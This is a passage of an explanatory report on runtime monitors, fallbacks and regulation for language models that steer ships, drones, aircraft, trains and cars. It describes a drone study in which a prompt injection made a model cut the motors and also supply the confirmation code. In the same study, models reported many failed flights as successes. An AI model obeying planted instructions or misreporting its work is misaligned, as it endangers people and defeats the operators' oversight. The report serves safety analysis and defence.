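Each value falls smoothly from 1 to 0 between its two limits. The model outputs the applicable rule and one of three actions: turn to starboard, turn to port (left) or keep course. A conventional planner converts the action into a heading.

In simulation, a ship travelling at 25 knots avoided a collision in all 22 encounters of a standard test set, each with one to three other ships. In another test, the navigation software ran on a small computer suitable for a vessel, and GPT-4.1 Nano took 0.64 seconds on average to answer. A ship at 25 knots travels about 8 metres in that time. The model ran on OpenAI's servers, so this setup would not work on a ship without a connection.

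The model chose the correct action 97% of the time in a head-on encounter but at most 85% of the time in an encounter with several ships. An occasional wrong answer may do little harm because a new one arrives a second later.

The bigger concern is how late the ship turns. The model's choice has no effect on the planner until the other ship is within 0.5 nautical miles, and it gets half its full weight at 0.3. In a head-on encounter with a ship travelling at 10 knots, the two close at 35 knots, so those distances leave only 51 and 31 seconds before a collision, which is hard to reconcile with "ample time". Agyei and colleagues acknowledge that experienced mariners might steer differently and that nobody has checked the manoeuvres against expert judgement.

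In the sample decision for the head-on case, the model called for an immediate turn to starboard when the time to the closest approach was −9 seconds, which means the ships had already passed each other.

A separate monitor could catch such errors, but CORALL does not appear to have one. A diagram of the system includes a validation step, yet the published algorithm passes the model's answer straight to the planner. The researchers judged compliance from the simulated ship's behaviour rather than proving it. They did not test the planner with simple fixed rules in place of the language model, so the results do not show what it adds.

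### Fallback, alerts and override in the MASS Code

A cargo ship that used either system would come under the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the non-mandatory Code in 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The Code is technology-neutral, so the same provisions apply to a VLM as to any other navigation software.

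An autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within the conditions it was designed for. If the ship as a whole leaves its operating limits, it should enter a fallback state that avoids harm to people, other ships and the environment. The designers must define this response in advance and be able to test it. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback.

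The ship should alert its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state, or needs to enter one but cannot. Each alert should help the operator understand the consequences and decide what to do. The ship should raise no more than one alert per situation where practicable, and as few high-priority alerts as possible.

A human master must always be responsible for the ship and have the means to intervene. This override should be simple and independent of the system it controls, and should "allow for control to be taken immediately".

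Christensen and colleagues designed Semantic Lookout around a 2024 draft of the Code, and the system fits much of the adopted version. Whether its fallback is "predefined" is debatable, because engineers define the method for generating paths in advance, but the paths depend on the camera image and the choice among them depends on a VLM. Holding position would be a much easier fallback to define and test.

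The override also deserves a closer look. When the operator moves the joystick, software blends the two commands:

```
thrust  =  (1 − α) · autopilot  +  (0.5 + 0.5α) · joystick
```

Here *α* rises from 0 to 1 over a set transition time. If the autopilot commands full thrust ahead and the operator commands full thrust astern, the vessel at first pushes ahead at half power. The two commands cancel only after a third of the transition. The effect is small at 1 knot, but a larger ship would need an override that cuts off the autopilot at once.

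Da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* reports that the IMO plans to start work on a mandatory version of the Code in 2028 and bring it into force in January 2032. Until then, the Code's effect depends largely on how national authorities use it when they approve ships. Da Luz warns of a "capability gap", in which a master is formally responsible but lacks the information, time or means to intervene. A 30-second wait for an explanation could contribute to such a gap.

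### Run-time assurance and drones

Aviation has its own standard for run-time assurance, ASTM International's F3269. Under this standard, a formal safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop the monitor, and a recovery function is the fallback.

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, applied this idea to drones commanded by language models. The model runs on the ground and issues commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point". A program called DroneServer checks each command before it reaches the autopilot. The checks cover altitude, speed, the drone's state and a geofence, a boundary the drone may not cross. If DroneServer rejects a command, it returns the reason and a suggested fix. An internal error in the checks also blocks the command.

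The researchers ran 1,010 simulated flights with 11 model configurations. In 110 of them, the instructions would have taken the drone outside the geofence. The models declined in 48 cases, DroneServer blocked the command in the other 62, and no drone left the geofence. By the formula for safe runs, 62 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%. The real rate is probably much lower, because the check is a calculation that always gives the same result for the same coordinates.

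A confirmation step for dangerous commands was less effective. DroneServer required the model to return a one-time code before it would cut the motors. When the researchers planted an instruction to cut the motors in the model's input, a model that followed the instruction also returned the code, and the simulated drone lost power. The check was not independent because the model that made the mistake also confirmed it. A check by a human or a fixed rule such as "never cut the motors in the air" would have been independent.

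The models were also poor at timing and at reporting results. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials. They reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes. True but misleading messages from DroneServer caused 23 of these false reports, such as "success" when the autopilot had accepted a command but the drone had not yet moved. A monitor therefore has to use the drone's measured position instead of the model's report.

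Ramos Silva and Burke also flew real quadcopters, but only inside netted cages, below 3 metres and at no more than 2 metres per second, with a safety pilot holding a kill switch. They describe the system as a prototype and do not claim it conforms to F3269. They did not develop its monitor to a formal assurance level, and the monitor mostly refuses commands instead of starting a recovery.

Refusing a command is usually enough for a drone that can hover, but the fixed-wing drone in the table would keep flying towards the geofence. It needs 71 metres to turn away, plus 20 metres for each second of delay, so with a one-second delay its recovery has to start at least 91 metres from the geofence.

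*PEACE* (2026) describes a similar safety layer that handles altitude and position errors differently. If a language model outputs an altitude outside the permitted band, the software changes it to the nearest permitted value. If the model outputs a position outside the geofence, the software cancels the command and triggers replanning. Correcting the altitude avoids a delay but can create a new hazard. For example, if the model outputs 80 metres to clear a 70-metre mast and the limit is 60 metres, the correction would put the drone on course to hit the mast. The corrected command therefore needs its own obstacle check.

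### Language models in air traffic control

A correctly worded air traffic control clearance can still be dangerous. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' replies with those of real tower controllers. In one example, late in a long exchange, a small aircraft was still following other traffic towards the runway. The real controller told the pilot where that traffic was, but Qwen2.5-14B told the pilot to contact ground control for taxi instructions, as if the aircraft had already landed. An automated judge and a human both gave the model's reply the lowest score for safety.

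In another example, a model cleared the aircraft to land without mentioning the traffic ahead, which the real controller had pointed out. Both raters gave the reply full marks for safety. A controller can legitimately clear an aircraft to land with another ahead, but the wording alone does not show whether there will be enough space between them. Checking this requires calculating the spacing from their positions and speeds.

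*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, software that simulates every aircraft's plan and looks for pairs that would come too close. It also simulates what would happen if the controller lost radio contact with all of them, since a clearance may be safe only if a later instruction gets through. Mallard resolves the earliest conflict and then repeats the simulation, because one change can remove other conflicts or create new ones.

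The same kind of check could be used on a language model's clearances before they reach the pilot. Suppose two airliners are 50 nautical miles apart at the same altitude, flying towards each other at 450 knots each. They close at 15 nautical miles per minute, so they will breach a 5-mile separation minimum in three minutes. A monitor that rejected the clearance immediately would leave time to ask for another. But the aircraft would still be flying towards each other, so the monitor also needs a prepared instruction that separates them.

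Many aircraft have another safeguard that does not depend on the controller. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) describes how an onboard collision-avoidance system, such as TCAS, directs pilots to climb or descend if earlier speed instructions have not resolved a conflict.

The layers need a clear order of priority. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. *AIRHILT* (2025) concludes from the accident that TCAS instructions must always take precedence over a controller's clearances. They must also take precedence over clearances written by a language model.

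Language models can also act as the monitor. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) tested how well six models could classify 94 synthetic scenarios as normal or dangerous at airports where pilots coordinate by radio without a controller. The best of 36 combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.964, where 1 would mean no missed dangers and no false alarms. If the two kinds of scenario were equally common, that would be three or four mistakes. Because this was the highest of 36 scores, performance on new scenarios would probably be lower. A model with this error rate can give pilots an extra warning, but it should not be the only safeguard.

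### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators have no binding standard yet for learned components. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) places such components in a development process with independent verification, according to *GURU* (2026). The first industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was still a draft in November 2026. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service.

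Ramos Silva and Burke report that only EASA has addressed language models, in a draft concept paper. The draft treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, because the aircraft's developer cannot control how it was made. Aviation assigns software a level from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure would not affect safety. The draft would limit a language model to level D or below and would not allow it to contribute to any hazard worse than a slight reduction in safety.

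A developer would therefore have to base any important safety claim on the monitor and the fallback, and assure both to the level that the hazard requires. The language model could not support such a claim, however well it performed in tests. EASA proposes an oversight system for its highest level of automation, independent of the AI in both function and technology. The system would monitor the AI, limit or override it, and alert the operator. DroneServer limits the model but does not alert anyone.

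### Interlocking and train protection

Railways already have equipment that checks a dispatcher's commands, and it would treat a command from a language model in the same way. Suppose a model requests a route for a train into platform 2:

1. The interlocking, the safety system that controls points and signals, checks that the track is clear, that the points are locked in position and that no other route conflicts. If any check fails, the signal stays red.
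2. If the checks pass, the interlocking locks the route and permits the train to travel to a certain point.
3. Automatic train protection calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop before that point. If the train goes faster, the system applies the brakes.

```
highest speed  =  √(2 · a · D)
```

With 600 metres left and a braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, the speed limit is 29 metres per second, or about 104 km/h. A real system also allows for reaction time, gradients and slippery rails.

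A bad route request should therefore cause a delay rather than a collision. The interlocking receives a request for a specific route and never has to interpret the model's text. This conclusion is based on the design of railway signalling, not on trials with language models.

Train protection covers only what its equipment can detect. It does not normally detect a lorry stuck on a level crossing or people working on the track. The workers' safety therefore depends on someone blocking the line. If a language model removed that block too early, the interlocking could treat the track as clear and let a train through.

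The risk is greatest when the equipment fails. Staff may then give a spoken or written instruction authorising a train to pass a red signal, which bypasses the interlocking. A language model could help staff look up the procedure, but it should not issue the authorisation. A model used to advise drivers needs similar care. If a driver switched off a faulty train protection system because of the model's incorrect advice, the system could not correct the mistake.

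Commands that are each safe can together bring traffic to a halt, even when the equipment works. On a single-track line, a model might send trains towards each other until every passing place was full and no train could move. The interlocking would prevent a collision but not the deadlock. A monitor for dispatching would have to simulate the timetable ahead, much as Mallard simulates flight plans, and reject any command that would leave the trains unable to pass each other.

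## Making the safety case and meeting the rules for road vehicles

Before a carmaker can sell a car that drives itself, it usually has to explain to an outside assessor why its test results show that the car is safe enough. The standard form for this explanation is a safety case, which consists of a claim, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each of those. If the evidence is that the car completed 3,000 simulated journeys, the safety case must also state which claim the journeys support and why they are enough to support it.

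### A short safety case

Suppose a language model proposes each manoeuvre, a monitor accepts or rejects it, and the fallback is to brake in lane. The car's operational design domain, meaning the conditions it is designed for, is city streets at up to 50 km/h. The main claim is that the model's proposals create no unreasonable risk of harm within this domain.

The argument is that a bad proposal can cause harm only if the monitor accepts it, the car acts on the rejection too late, or the fallback is dangerous. To rule out these three cases, the carmaker has to support six smaller claims.

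| Claim | Possible evidence | How an assessor could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: a proposal that satisfies the rules is safe | Hazard analysis, legal review, scenario tests | No rule covers a cyclist riding against the traffic |
| Perception: the monitor has data on every relevant road user | Sensor tests by object, distance and weather | A missed pedestrian makes every rule about pedestrians appear satisfied |
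| Independence: whatever misleads the model does not also mislead the monitor | Analysis of shared parts, faults injected at the sensor | Both use the same camera, map or chip |
| Timing: the car starts braking soon enough | Longest response times on the car's own computer | The tests measured averages, or the chip was idle |
| Fallback: braking in lane leaves the car acceptably safe | Brake tests on wet roads, a study of where the car stops | The car blocks an ambulance or is hit from behind |
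| Code: the monitor applies its rules correctly | Mathematical proof | The proof covers an older version |

The claim about code is the easiest to support, but even a perfect proof of it would not support the other five. The claims about rules and perception are the hardest because nobody can list every situation on a street. The main claim holds only if all six are true. If the doubts about each are independent, an assessor who is 95% confident in each claim can be only about 74% confident in all six.

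The language model's accuracy is not one of the six claims. This fits Zheng and colleagues' advice against making such a model the trusted core of a vehicle. They recommend writing a "contract" for each learned component that lists the conditions the component needs and the properties its output should have. A contract for pedestrian detection might cover daylight and distances up to 40 metres, and require the output "unknown" outside those limits. Engineers would revise the contract whenever the model, its training data or the operating conditions changed.

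### What the four standards cover

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory error that turns "reject" into "accept" or a programming mistake in the switch. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards that need no ASIL are marked QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary good development practice. A driverless car that might accelerate into a pedestrian would normally rate ASIL D, since nobody on board can intervene.

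ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough. The camera may be unable to pick out dark clothing at night, or the rules may omit horse riders. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the known dangers, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Most language-model errors fall under this standard, because a model that reports a nonexistent tram is usually running as its developers built it.

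In *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, Awaad, Elged and colleagues turned requirements based on these two standards into rules for a monitor. They connected the monitor to Baidu's Apollo software in a simulator and deliberately introduced faults into Apollo's code. When they doubled the speed limit that Apollo used, the monitor recorded 227 violations in two minutes, compared with none in a normal run.

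The standards do not specify the numbers in such rules. The researchers' safe-distance formula assumes that the car responds in 0.01 seconds, which gives a gap of about 77 metres at 25 metres per second. Raising the response time to half a second increases the gap to 114 metres. An assessor therefore has to check where each number came from and whether the monitor enforces it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers set safety requirements for the learned component, show that its training and test data suit those requirements, analyse its errors and continue to monitor it after release. In the example, they would do this for the language model and any neural network that supplies data to the monitor.

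UL 4600 is about the safety case itself. It lists topics that the case must address, such as machine learning, maintenance and interactions with pedestrians, and the developer must justify leaving any out. It also requires independent assessment and measurements that show when a claim is no longer true in service. It does not require a monitor or set a pass mark for one. All four standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

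### Dividing an ASIL D requirement

ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a strict requirement between two elements, a step called decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can be divided in three ways:

```
ASIL D  →  ASIL C  +  ASIL A
           ASIL B  +  ASIL B
           ASIL D  +  QM
```

Each element must be able to meet the original requirement alone. The two must also be independent enough that a fault in one does not spread to the other and no single cause defeats both, unless another safeguard controls that cause. The limits on random hardware failures and the tests of the combined system stay at the level for ASIL D.

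In the example, a designer will tend to prefer the third option, which assigns QM to the language model and ASIL D to the monitor, the switch and the fallback. The standard recommends giving the higher level to a safety mechanism rather than to the function it protects. The alternative is to develop a network with billions of parameters to an ASIL, but the methods for doing so include tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and a learned network has no such code.

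Under this division, the monitor must meet the requirement alone, so everything it depends on must also meet ASIL D, including any camera it shares with the model. Classifying the model as QM lowers the cost of developing it, but doesn't lower the cost of developing pedestrian detection to ASIL D.

Dividing the requirement this way makes sense because a monitor with a few simple rules is small enough to verify, and developers can improve the model without verifying the monitor again. The draft European guidance for aircraft takes a similar approach by limiting language models to low assurance levels.

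The strongest argument against relying on ASIL decomposition is that it deals with faults, while the most worrying errors can occur without any fault. Engineers can develop a monitor flawlessly to ASIL D and still give it an incomplete rule. Its ASIL also does not measure how often it misses a cyclist in fog, which falls under ISO 21448.

A QM label also puts no limit on how often the model is wrong. If the model makes dangerous proposals a thousand times as often, a thousand times as many get past the same monitor. The fallback also runs a thousand times as often, which causes more sudden stops.

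The division is reasonable for dangers that the monitor can detect from its own evidence, such as a path that runs into an object visible to its lidar, but not for those where it has to rely on the model's interpretation, such as a police officer's gesture. In both cases, the carmaker should also set a maximum error rate for the model, even though ISO 26262 does not require one at QM.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

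In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems with the same technical requirements, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. Under the first, UN Regulation No. 185, countries approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. The second is a global technical regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template that countries such as the United States and China can choose whether to write into national law.

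Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. It covers systems that do all the driving, from Level 3 upwards, so it does not apply to Level 2 cars like the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

The regulation does not require a separate runtime monitor. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global text mandates no specific technology and sets no numerical performance limits. But the car must be able to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a controlled stop, when it can no longer drive safely and nobody takes over. Some part of the system has to detect when this is necessary, and a monitor is an obvious way to do it.

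The manufacturer submits a safety case showing that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, rather than passing a fixed test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, objects that nobody has defined how to measure such a driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lets manufacturers choose a method and explain it. The manufacturer likewise proposes acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms for the monitor, and the assessor decides whether the reasons are good enough.

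The assessor also checks whether the tests cover the conditions the car will meet. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, explains that scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that need prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. A language model can produce a dangerous plan on a quiet street with every sensor working, a case that does not fit neatly into any of these categories. A carmaker should therefore also inject bad plans into normal scenes.

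### Reporting what the monitor does

Manufacturers must report serious events to the authorities after a car goes on sale, but the regulation does not appear to require a report each time a monitor intervenes. One reportable event is a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when the car needs one. In April 2026 SAE, an engineering standards body, pointed out that this requirement does not cover a car that reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or one that comes into conflict with other traffic on the way there (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

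On this reading, a robotaxi that stops across the exit of a fire station does not count as failing to reach the condition. In July, the working group removed provisions on choosing a stopping place from its draft guidance. It postponed the question of cars whose stopping place contributes to a collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). If the monitor rejects a plan and the model's next one passes, the car never enters the condition, so this heading would not cover that intervention either.

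Regular figures on interventions could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The European Commission presented research on such early indicators in October 2026, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash was paired with a normal drive, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time. A rising number of rejected plans could give a similar warning, but only if the manufacturer also reported how far the cars had driven and how many rejections were false alarms.

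### The EU, the UK, the United States and China

The EU's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles require a safety management system, an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept, and reports of data from cars in use. An amendment in March 2026 added technical requirements for automated parking. The EU is expected to bring Regulation No. 185 into its approval system.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. It makes an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves, but leaves much of the detail to later regulations. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

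In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard specifically covers automated driving. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and states can require permits. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. It plans to include chapters on safety cases and emergency responders. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

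China's delegate told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Since 2021, China's industry ministry has also barred carmakers from adding or updating automated-driving functions by software update without approval.

| | Separate runtime monitor | Reports of each intervention | Approval of a new model version |
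|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not required | No, only of specified events | Needed if the update affects the approval |
| EU | Not required | No, but some in-use data | Needed if the update affects the approval |
| UK | Not required by the Act | Depends on later regulations | Depends on later regulations |
| United States | Not required | No, mainly crashes | No federal approval |
| China | Unclear for the new rule | Unclear for the new rule | Needed for automated-driving functions |

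### When the language model changes

The UN's existing regulation on software updates requires a manufacturer to have an audited process for deciding whether an update affects anything the approval authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. This works well for a new braking limit, which an engineer can compare with the old one. It is harder to apply to a retrained language model, which may behave differently in thousands of situations that no one can list in advance.

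Regulators have not decided where the threshold lies. System updates and end-to-end AI are both listed for the second phase of work on Regulation No. 185, and draft amendments are due by January 2029. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a system's decision or find its cause.

In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested that authorities assess how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes instead of approving each new model. This would let companies release safety improvements quickly. But a good process can still produce a model that is worse in some situations, as happened with Bloomfield and colleagues' retrained network.

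When a car has a separate monitor, not every update to its language model needs a new review by the authority. If only the model changes, the evidence about the monitor's code and the brakes still holds. The carmaker can run the old and new models through the same scenarios and compare how often the monitor rejects their plans, how often it misses a dangerous plan and how often the car has to stop. A marked rise in any of these rates should trigger a new review, as should any change to the monitor, its sensors or its perception software, because the whole safety case depends on them.

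### What NVIDIA's certificates cover

Carmakers that buy a driving system get some of the safety evidence from its supplier. NVIDIA's 2025 brief on Halos lists certificates from two German testing organisations. TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's development process and its DriveOS 6.0 operating system to ISO 26262 at ASIL D. TÜV Rheinland assessed the DRIVE AV driving software against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems. The brief came out a year before Regulation No. 185 was adopted, so this assessment was not made under the new regulation.

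The DriveOS certificate is useful evidence that the operating system will run the monitor reliably, but not that the monitor's rules are complete. A certified operating system will still run a plan to drive through a red light. The brief also mentions more than 22,000 "platform safety monitors", which presumably detect faults in chips and software, since the brief lists the guardrails on the driving plan separately.

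NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory, accredited by the American body ANAB, which checks how partners integrate their products with Halos. A partner receives a report and a certificate to pass on to the organisations responsible for final certification or approval. The certificate is not itself an approval to put the car on the road. Because NVIDIA has a commercial interest in its partners' success, an approval authority should ask to see the tests behind the certificate.

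The carmaker still has to define the operating conditions, test the sensors where it has mounted them, and decide where the car may stop. It has to measure the brakes and tyres of the actual car, because a monitor can still overestimate the brakes even when the operating system is certified. It also has to show that the complete system responds in time when every program is running.

The UK and its vehicle approval agency have proposed exploring separate approval for the driving system under Regulation No. 185, so that a supplier would not have to repeat the whole assessment for every car model. They acknowledge that the requirements are hard to divide, that suppliers might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. They suggest that the supplier and the vehicle manufacturer share the safety management requirements and that testing still take place in the vehicle.
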